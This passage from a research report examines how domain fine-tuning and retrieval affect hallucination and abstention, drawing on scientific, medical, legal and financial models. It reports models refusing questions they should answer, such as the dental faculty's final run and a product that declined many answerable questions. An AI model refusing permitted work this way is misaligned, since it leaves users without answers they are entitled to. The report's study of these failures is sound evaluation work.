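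RAG can avoid this problem because a developer can take a prompt that contains the figure, delete the figure, and change the target answer to an abstention. Nobody then has to judge how close a guess came. Training on both prompts, which are identical except for the figure, would also force the model to check whether the figure is there. Otherwise, it might just learn to be cautious about obscure companies.

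SimpleQA comes closest to testing fine details. Its questions often ask for a small fact about a fairly well-known subject, such as the month and year a particular update to a version of Windows was released. The Meta team thinks that familiarity with the subject makes models overconfident about such details. The same risk applies when a model is asked for a famous company's revenue in one quarter. With the added sentence in its prompt, the team's tuned model declined 93 percent of the SimpleQA questions, and about 30 percent of the answers it did give were wrong.

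## Released domain models compared with the general models they were built from

A hospital or an accounting firm can download a model already trained on medical papers or company filings instead of fine-tuning one itself. Many of these specialist models were built from a published general model, so researchers can ask both models the same questions and see what the extra training changed.

### What a pair of models can show

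For each question *q*, subtract the general model's score from the specialist's, then average over all *N* questions:

Δ = (1/*N*) Σ [score_specialist(*q*) − score_general(*q*)].

A hard question lowers both models' scores, so difficulty largely cancels out in Δ, the difference between them. If the prompts and settings are also the same, Δ measures the net effect of everything the specialist's developers did. Buyers need to know this net effect, which reflects how companies and laboratories specialize models in practice.

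Δ doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference. Developers may continue a model's pretraining on journals, fine-tune it on thousands of instructions, mix in general conversations, or do all three. If the resulting model abstains less than its general partner, the cause could be training examples that always give an answer, or the loss of refusal examples from the original training. Some developers also start from a raw base model and do their own general instruction training. If their model is compared with the original maker's chat version, Δ includes the difference in instruction training as well as the effect of the domain.

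### Seven scientific models and their partners

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) applied this design to science in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, 500 each for engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social and behavioral sciences, and the arts and humanities. Each prompt names a concept, usually taken from a survey paper with more than 100 citations. The model writes a paragraph of about 200 words on the concept, then lists supporting references. They tested 18 models, made up of seven scientific models, their seven general counterparts, two older Llama 2 chat models and two commercial systems.

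The benchmark covers three types of error:

- Unverifiable claims are ones that a trustworthy source does not support. Two programs split each paragraph into separate claims and check them. OpenFActScore uses the survey paper, and VeriScore uses web search results.
- Overclaims state something too broadly or too confidently. No program measures this directly, so the researchers scored how assertive the wording was, from 1 to 6, and recorded the average log probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
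- False attributions are references to publications that do not exist. A measure called CiteVal looks them up in Crossref, a registry of publications.

As a group, the domain models scored lower than the general models. Their median score for factual support was 0.632 against 0.667 on OpenFActScore and 0.600 against 0.647 on VeriScore, and their median citation score was 0 against 0.182. They also assigned their own text a lower probability and worded it slightly more assertively. These differences were small, between 0.13 and 0.36 standard deviations, and with thousands of responses even trivial differences are statistically significant.

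The averages for each pair are less uniform. Each cell gives the general model first and the specialist second:

| Specialist (general partner) | Support in survey paper | Citation score | Typical token probability | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B (Tulu 2 7B) | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 85% → 80% | 4.77 → 4.82 |
| SciLitLLM1.5 7B (Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 89% → 84% | 4.78 → 4.75 |
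| OpenScholar 8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 70% → 69% | 4.79 → 4.79 |
| S1-Base 8B (Qwen3 8B) | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 91% → 87% | 4.85 → 4.91 |
| SciLitLLM1.5 14B (Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 89% → 90% | 4.81 → 4.79 |
| S1-Base 32B (Qwen3 32B) | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 86% → 90% | 4.83 → 4.85 |
| SciTulu 70B (Tulu 2 70B) | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 81% → 84% | 4.79 → 4.80 |

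(The token probabilities are converted from the published average log probabilities.)

In the survey paper, support fell by 5 to 7 points in the four pairs built on Qwen models and by 2 points for OpenScholar, and it hardly changed for SciTulu. The four Qwen-based specialists were trained further on scientific text before fine-tuning, while SciTulu and OpenScholar were only fine-tuned. Continued pretraining might therefore reduce support more than fine-tuning alone, but the four specialists also share a family of general models, which could equally explain the pattern.

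### How much the factual scores depend on length

VeriScore rewards a model for the share of its claims that web pages support and also for making enough claims. If a response makes *n* claims and *s* of them are supported, its score is

2*s*/(*n* + *K*),

as long as *s* is no larger than *K*, which is 19 here, the median number of claims across models. A model that writes less scores lower even if its claims are just as accurate.

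Abu Ahmad and colleagues had the budget to run VeriScore on only three of the pairs. OpenScholar scored 0.629 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.604. They credit OpenScholar's design, which retrieves scientific papers before answering, although they describe the test as closed-book and its prompts supplied no passages. OpenScholar's longer responses are a simpler explanation. It made 19.2 claims per response and Llama made 17.8, and solving the formula for *s*/*n* with these averages gives a supported share of about 62 or 63 percent for both. SciLitLLM1.5 7B scored lower than Qwen2.5 7B, but it also wrote less, and the same calculation gives 64 percent for SciLitLLM and 63 percent for Qwen. For the two 70B models it gives 69 percent each. These estimates are rough because they use averages, but they show little sign that web-checked accuracy changed in any of the three pairs.

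OpenFActScore still shows a drop in most pairs. To check the two programs, the researchers asked two people per field to judge 958 claims. VeriScore's results matched the human judgments 69 percent of the time and OpenFActScore's 61 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.27 for VeriScore and only 0.05 for OpenFActScore. Between the human judges themselves, it was only 0.30.

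VeriScore had an advantage because the judges relied mainly on the search results it had retrieved. Its sources were also uneven, and the website it used most often for the arts and humanities was Facebook. All the judged claims came from the two commercial systems, so nobody checked how well either program works on a specialist model's prose. OpenFActScore has a further weakness as evidence of error, because it counts a true claim as unsupported if the survey paper omits it. Both S1-Base models made more claims than the general models they were built from, which gave them more chances to go beyond the survey.

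The finding on factual support is therefore weaker than the group comparison suggests. Still, neither program showed a clear gain, which is evidence against the expectation that scientific training makes a model more accurate about science.

### Less certain inside, more assertive in words

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models are less confident internally but sound more confident, probably because they have picked up the assertive style of scientific papers. If the same holds for missing figures, such a model would state Northmere's revenue flatly even when its probabilities were widely spread. Software that read those probabilities could still replace the answer with an abstention, but the wording would not warn the analyst.

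Only two of the seven pairs, SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B, show both halves of this pattern. All four specialists with 8 billion parameters or fewer gave their text a lower probability than their partners did, while the three larger ones gave theirs a higher probability. The two Llama 2 chat models exaggerate the gap between the group averages, because they had very high token probabilities and no direct specialist partner in the comparison. Leaving them out shrinks the gap by more than half.

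The implication may be worse for the larger models, SciLitLLM1.5 14B and S1-Base 32B, which were more confident than the general models they were built from but produced text with less support in the survey papers. If those support scores are right, a filter for low token probabilities would flag less of the domain models' text than of the general models' text, when it should flag more.

Neither measure is a good indicator of whether a model would acknowledge missing information. The difference in wording between the groups is 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 6, too small for a reader to notice. Token probability depends on style as well as knowledge, since a model can strongly favor one fact but spread probability across many ways to phrase it. Llama 2 7B gave its tokens a typical probability of 92 percent and Llama 3.1 8B only 70 percent, yet Llama 3.1 had the higher score for factual support.

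### Specialists that left out references

The request for references comes closer to the problem of missing figures. A reference, like a revenue figure, is specific and easy to format, and a model often can't recall it. The prompt supplied no documents and did not mention that the model could decline. The paper's appendix counts how often each model abstained anyway:

| Specialist (general partner) | Abstentions on references, of 2,500 | References per response |
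|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B (Tulu 2 7B) | 1,223 → 91 | 1.1 → 0.2 |
| SciLitLLM1.5 7B (Qwen2.5 7B) | 1 → 230 | 8.0 → 5.6 |
| OpenScholar 8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5 → 21 | 9.3 → 5.7 |
| S1-Base 8B (Qwen3 8B) | 3 → 110 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| SciLitLLM1.5 14B (Qwen2.5 14B) | 1 → 40 | 5.7 → 5.5 |
| S1-Base 32B (Qwen3 32B) | 3 → 304 | 7.7 → 5.7 |
| SciTulu 70B (Tulu 2 70B) | 7 → 7 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

Five of the seven specialists abstained more often than the general models they were built from, whereas answer-only fine-tuning made models abstain less often in the controlled experiments. Excluding the first pair, the specialists abstained 712 times in 15,000 prompts and the general models 20 times. The count includes responses from which the software could extract no references, so some of these abstentions may be garbled reference lists. SciTulu 7B abstained less often than its general model, but instead of supplying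 real references it often repeated the two examples in the prompt, which the researchers counted as neither references nor abstentions.

All seven specialists also listed fewer references, which can lower their citation scores even if the share of genuine references stays the same. CiteVal has the same form as VeriScore, with a target of 5 references instead of 19 claims. If SciTulu 70B had kept Tulu's share of genuine references but listed 2.1 instead of 5.1, its score would have dropped from 0.30 to about 0.18, which matches its actual score. It may well have invented fewer references than Tulu. Shorter lists alone would have left S1-Base 32B at about 0.33, but it scored 0.23, so a smaller share of its references was probably genuine. It was less reliable overall even though it abstained on 12 percent of the prompts.

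CiteVal is fairly reliable and matched a manual check on 90 percent of 115 references. But it gives 0 to any response without a valid reference, so a model that can't recall a genuine one scores the same whether it invents references or declines to list any.

The models almost never abstained on the paragraph task. The seven domain models did so 12 times in 17,500, and the general models they were built from did so 5 times. This is to be expected, since the prompt asks for a model's best knowledge of an established concept. The benchmark also has no category for numerical errors. Its example of an unverifiable claim is that meditation produces an effect "in 73% of clinical cases", so an invented figure can count as unsupported, but the results don't separate figures from other claims.

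### Medical models as a group

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6 percent for the general models and 51.3 percent for the medical ones.

The 25-point gap is far larger than any in SciFactCheck, but it is between groups of models, not matched pairs. An earlier version of the paper compared recent general models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, with medical models from 2023, such as Meditron and MedAlpaca. It noted that older models, including the medical ones, tended to start with low resistance to hallucination. A hospital could reasonably use such a comparison to choose among available tools, but the comparison doesn't show that medical training caused the difference, because the general models may simply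 be newer and larger.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) repeats the two medians and argues that weaker general ability does not explain the difference between them, because the medical group scored 88.7 percent on general performance and the general group 85.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A non-significant difference does not establish that the groups are equally able, and similar scores on ordinary tasks would not remove differences in the models' age or size. The paper suggests that narrow clinical training gives a model strong expectations about what a case should contain, while broad training keeps it better calibrated. This explanation is plausible and resembles the one for the invented amounts in financial summaries, but the comparison does not test it.

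*MedVH* found the same pattern in models that interpret both medical images and text. The medical models did better than general ones on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more on six types of task designed to provoke hallucination.

### A medical pair with a fact removed

Google's MedGemma 4B is a medical version of its general model Gemma 3 4B, so the two can be compared directly. Medical training improved the answers to open-ended questions. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, three physicians rated the responses to each question, and "inaccurate" made up 15.4 percent of the ratings for MedGemma and 18.5 percent for Gemma.

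*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tests the same pair of models on abstention. It uses multiple-choice questions that each describe a patient, taken from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1 mini identified the fact that mattered most for the answer and rewrote the question without it, and the researchers added an option to abstain. Of these comparisons, this one is the closest to a test of insufficient context, because the patient description works much like a retrieved document that lacks the needed detail.

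The two models answered about 700 questions from each source under four kinds of prompt, with or without worked examples and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. MedGemma abstained less in all eight settings. These are the averages when the key fact was missing:

| Model | Matched the original answer | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5% | 67.9% | 2.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 37.2% | 61.9% | 0.9% |

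MedGemma admitted gaps less readily than the general model it was built from, but it still gave fewer wrong answers because it picked the original answer more often. It would therefore score higher under any rule that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, though a doctor might not prefer it. Human reviewers judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of 49 rewritten questions, for example by asking for more information or ordering a test. Matching the original answer on such questions depends largely on knowing what is typical, and a typical answer can be wrong for a particular patient.

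On MedQA, Gemma abstained on 2.1 percent of the complete questions and 2.4 percent of those with a fact removed, while MedGemma abstained on 0.7 and 0.8 percent. Removing a fact barely changed either rate, so Gemma's extra abstentions do not show that it was better at noticing the missing fact. Medical training seems to have made a model that rarely abstained even readier to answer. It could not have done much damage to Gemma's ability to detect missing facts, because Gemma had almost no such ability before the training.

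The prompt's instruction to make a "best effort" and its statement that only one option was correct may have contributed to the low abstention rates. Yet Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 71 percent of the altered MedQA questions in one setting, so high rates were possible. The choice of general model affected abstention far more than whether it had medical training. Because the models chose every answer from a list, the test can't show whether MedGemma would invent a dose if it had to write one.

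### Newer systems and other professions

*Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care*, a review, cites a comparison of models with between 220 million and 175 billion parameters in which smaller domain models often matched or beat larger general ones on the tasks they were built for. A model can improve at such tasks while abstaining less, as MedGemma did.

More recent results favor general models, at least in medicine. Okoone's secondhand report, *General-purpose large language models outperformed specialized clinical AI tools*, gives scores on HealthBench, which measures how closely responses match the judgment of clinical experts. GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 77, while two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, scored 62.6 and 61.3. The general models also did better on 100 real queries from physicians. The comparison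 is between finished products, not between domain models and their own base models, so the gap could come from the underlying models, the search systems or the instructions around them. The scores also don't measure how often each product admitted that it lacked information.

The general models in the matched comparisons date from 2023 to 2025. A domain model built on one of the strongest models of late 2026 might keep more of its general training, or might invent more convincing details, and these results don't show which. The comparisons also don't include a legal or financial model. For finance, the closest evidence is still Li and Liu's controlled experiment, in which a small model tuned on financial language invented amounts. Li and Liu built that model for the study, and a commercial developer may have used better data and included training examples with missing figures.

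## Reports from systems in professional use

Few organizations publish how their AI systems fail in professional use, and fewer explain how they trained those systems. The University of Toronto's dental faculty has published both for a series of models that an administrator fine-tuned on the faculty's policies.

### Six fine-tuning runs at a dental faculty

The faculty has 94 policy documents, on matters such as needlestick injuries and controlled substances. Limberger, in *Fine-tuning vs. RAG*, describes trying to train these policies into a model that would run on the faculty's own equipment. Limberger, a web and Linux administrator, worked alone and without a budget. The University of Toronto Faculty of Dentistry's *Six Failed Runs* gives the results:

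1. Training on the 94 documents with default settings produced polished answers that contained invented email addresses, names of forms the faculty had never used, and policies that did not exist.
2. With more examples and an instruction to stick to policy content, wrong answers became more convincing but no rarer.
3. Limberger fixed faults in the software that read the documents and compressed the model. The model still mixed real terms with invented procedures.
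4. A model trained on 164 curated question-answer pairs did well on practice questions. It then gave users more invented email addresses and form names, and answered questions it should have declined.
5. Another method trained the model to answer with documents in its prompt. It got six practice questions out of six right with a retrieval step, but without one it did worse than a model with no fine-tuning.
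6. After longer training on 2,198 pairs, the model got ten practice questions out of ten right. Users then found references to nonexistent documents, wrong content under real document numbers, and refusals to answer questions that the training had covered.

Like a revenue figure, an email address has a predictable format but details that are hard to predict. The last run shows that a tuned model can both invent details and refuse questions it should answer. The faculty does not say whether any training pairs contained refusals, which might explain the mistaken ones.

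This account doesn't include the number of user questions or failures, so an error rate can't be calculated. Most runs also changed several things at once. The practice tests were far too short to be reassuring, since a model that fails a quarter of the time would still score ten out of ten in about 6 percent of attempts.

The faculty also announces that accuracy "jumped from 50.4% to 87.5% overnight" when it switched to retrieval, but it did not measure this on its own system. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) obtained both figures in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* by testing Mistral 7B on 910 multiple-choice questions about American news from late 2023. They trained the model on encyclopedia text, and the questions did not test whether it would abstain. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered accuracy from 87.5 to 81.0 percent for Mistral and from 58.5 to 32.6 percent for Llama 2 7B.

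Limberger calls the retrieval system a proof of concept, although the University of Toronto Faculty of Dentistry reports that clinicians and staff use it daily. The users' complaints remain good evidence that fine-tuning on genuine policies did not stop these models from inventing details, but weak evidence that it caused the inventions, because the faculty has not published the original models' answers to the same questions.

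### Commercial legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) audited three retrieval tools sold to American lawyers. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not choose questions based on the tools' performance. The questions covered general research, differences between jurisdictions, recent changes in the law, and simple facts about cases, and some contained false premises.

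The researchers labeled every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Another person, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original label on 85 percent of 48 sampled responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
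| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The "incomplete" category covers both refusals and correct answers without citations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, so its documents must often have lacked the answer. Many of its refusals may therefore have been proper abstentions. But excluding incomplete responses, about 46 percent of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 21 percent for Lexis+ AI.

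Some errors came from retrieved text that only resembled what the user wanted. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, which probably explains why the search found it. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. In Westlaw's tool, faulty reasoning was the most common cause, contributing to 61 percent of hallucinations, often when the retrieved text seemed relevant.

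The vendors disputed the results. The first version of the audit left out Westlaw's tool because its owner, Thomson Reuters, had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the researchers for quoting an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without acknowledging that the claim was about the tool they had not tested. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and its tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal research tools.

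Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal tests showed about 90 percent accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis also said its internal data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* states that the company's promise is "not perfection" but that all linked legal citations are free of hallucination. A link to a real case can meet that standard even if the case does not support the answer.

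These figures may not conflict, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions, while Dahn's figure reflects ordinary use. The researchers do not present their rates as estimates of how often lawyers receive a hallucination, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask. Their audit also can't show the effect of fine-tuning, because the tools are closed and it did not compare tuned and untuned versions.

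The audited tools date from spring 2024. Newer results come from systems that researchers built themselves. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four models and studied the answers to 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law.

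Rates per answer look much worse than rates per claim. On data protection law, GPT-5 with keyword search had only 1.5 percent of its claims marked as hallucinations, but its answers averaged 17.9 claims. If each of *n* claims independently has a probability *r* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*,

which is about 24 percent here. The measured rate was 20.1 percent.

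The rates are also approximate because two of the measures Das and colleagues report are inconsistent. The stricter rate counts only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the broader one. But for the same GPT-5 system on civil law, the stricter rate is 16.6 percent of answers and the broader rate is 8.3 percent. The two measures must differ in some way that their definitions do not explain.

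### Company reports and a financial chatbot

For financial filings, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, checked numbers in summaries of the section of American annual reports in which managers discuss the year's results. The lead author took the summaries of 20 reports by each of three general models and searched the reports for the source of every number. These are the shares with errors:

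| Model | All wrong numbers | Invented outright | Real number, wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 6.48% | 0.81% | 2.43% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.97% | 0.79% | 1.59% |
| GPT-4 | 5.74% | 0% | 3.28% |

(The remaining errors include bad rounding and arithmetic. For Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the published categories add up to slightly less than the total.)

Judging from the percentages, the author checked about 250 numbers for each Claude model and 122 for GPT-4. The two Claude models invented about two numbers each. GPT-4 invented none, but its true rate could still be as high as about 2.5 percent. Even Claude 2.1, which had the lowest error rate, got about ten numbers wrong in 20 summaries, an average of one for every two summaries.

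The models worked from reports containing hundreds of numbers, and nobody asked them for a figure the reports lacked, so their low rate of invented figures doesn't show how they would have answered the analyst's question about Northmere. These models are also long out of date.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes results from an internal field test of a retrieval-based financial chatbot in use in Korea. Some of the researchers work at KakaoBank, a Korean online bank, but the paper does not name the company that runs the chatbot.

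Human assessors rated 2,265 responses and flagged 960 as errors, a category that also included outdated source documents and overlong answers. Financial experts then examined 434 of the flagged responses and found hallucinations in 224. Assuming the same proportion among all 960 gives the paper's estimate of 21.9 percent:

(224/434) × 960 / 2,265 ≈ 0.219.

The paper does not explain how the team chose the 434. The rate would be 9.9 percent if none of the other flagged responses contained a hallucination, and 33.1 percent if all of them did. Both limits assume that the 1,305 responses the assessors did not flag contained no hallucinations.

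In 65 of the 224 hallucinations, the chatbot answered although the retrieved text lacked the evidence, and in 11 it refused although the evidence was there. Another 73 contained fabricated details, and 22 had wrong numbers. By the same extrapolation, in about 6 percent of all responses the chatbot answered when it should have abstained. The paper does not report how many questions lacked evidence, so the chatbot may have abstained correctly on most of them or on very few.

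### Products tested on missing answers

An auditor who knows in advance which answers the documents lack can measure abstention directly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) does this for three commercial retrieval products. All three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same documents into every product. A later check found that the documents lacked the answers to 18 questions. The researchers call these questions canaries. They had not planted the gaps, but they kept them as a test and ran every question three times, giving 54 trials per product:

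| Product and model | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Of those, wrong | Declined when the documents had the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 | 3 | About 10% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 | 6 | About 2% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 | 20 | Under 1% |

(The last column follows from the published abstention rates.)

Google's product nearly always answered, and 33 of its 53 answers were correct, evidently from parametric knowledge. Because the product had instructions to rely on the documents, do Rosario and colleagues count all 53 as violations. The 20 wrong answers matter more under this report's definition of a fabricated figure. For questions about a company's private documents, the model would have little relevant knowledge, so its share of wrong answers would probably be much higher, though the study did not test this.

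CustomGPT.ai's product answered the fewest of these 18 questions. It answered three and OpenAI's answered four, though, a difference that could easily be chance, and it declined about five times as many answerable questions as OpenAI's. Under the researchers' main scoring rule, which deducts 4 points for a wrong answer and corresponds to an answering threshold of 80 percent, OpenAI's product came first of the three and CustomGPT.ai's came last. This ranking and the researchers' release of their transcripts make the commercial interest less worrying.

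The prompts for OpenAI's and Google's products included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. The prompt for CustomGPT.ai's product did not, because of an oversight that the researchers found afterwards. Google's product answered almost every time despite the instruction, whereas such instructions worked well in several laboratory tests.

CustomGPT.ai's product seems to abstain mainly when its search finds nothing. It cited no sources for 258 of the 289 answerable questions it declined, but 98 percent of its wrong answers to answerable questions cited a source. Abstaining this way would do little to protect an analyst asking about Northmere, because the search would return three chunks about the company's revenue.

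The comparison covers short questions about public facts, with the models' reasoning switched off or set to minimum. It doesn't include a fine-tuned version of any product, so it can't show whether domain training would have changed these rates.

### An invented diagnosis with invented doses

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that invented details entered a patient's medical record. A healthy London man in his twenties received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his record with him.

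A man's medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that helps medical practices process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary described chest pain and probable heart disease, stated that he had type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs with doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

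A health service representative called the case a one-off human error. A staff member had spotted the mistake and begun correcting the summary, but then saved the original version by accident. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

Nolan reviewed the patient's records, so the false entries are well documented, but their cause is less clear. The tool appeared to be processing a document, but Nolan does not describe its contents. The address looks like placeholder text, so the tool may have accurately summarized a sample letter or filled in a nearly empty form. It is also unclear from the report whether anyone had fine-tuned the model.

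The best-known court cases are even less informative about retrieval. Magesh and colleagues mention a New York lawyer sanctioned for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, but they give no indication that the model had legal documents in its prompt.

### Errors that nobody reports

Users report the errors they notice, and they have little reason to check a plausible number. Suppose a system produces 100 false figures, 20 of them absurd and 80 plausible, and users catch 90 percent of the absurd ones but only 10 percent of the plausible ones. They will report 18 absurd figures and 8 plausible ones. Absurd figures make up 69 percent of the reports but only 20 percent of the errors, and 74 false figures remain in use.

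The Toronto and London cases both fit this pattern. Someone who writes to an invented email address soon finds it doesn't work, and a healthy young man knows that nobody has diagnosed him with diabetes. If the summary had given a diabetic patient twice the correct dose of a familiar drug, the patient might not have noticed. Journalists are also more likely to write about "Health City" than about a slightly wrong number.

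The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England that patients are often the ones who notice such mistakes. These tools transcribe consultations rather than retrieve documents, but detection is limited in the same way. Patients can recognize a false account of their own health more easily than a wrong laboratory value.

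Premise denials are hard to catch because they discourage users from looking for the figure. Correct abstentions are also rarely recorded, since users have no error to report.

Automatic monitoring doesn't yet solve this. When Cho and colleagues asked models to label responses, GPT-5 correctly classified only 62.5 percent of refusals as justified or unjustified. Commercial models tended to treat justified refusals as faults. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 49.0 to 43.3 percent after fine-tuning on labels alone, but reached 75.0 percent when the training examples also explained whether the context could answer the question.

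Checking a random sample of the responses that nobody flagged would give a better estimate. The Korean field test had 1,305 of these. If 5 percent of them contained a hallucination that had looked right to the assessors, the estimated rate would rise from 21.9 to 24.7 percent.
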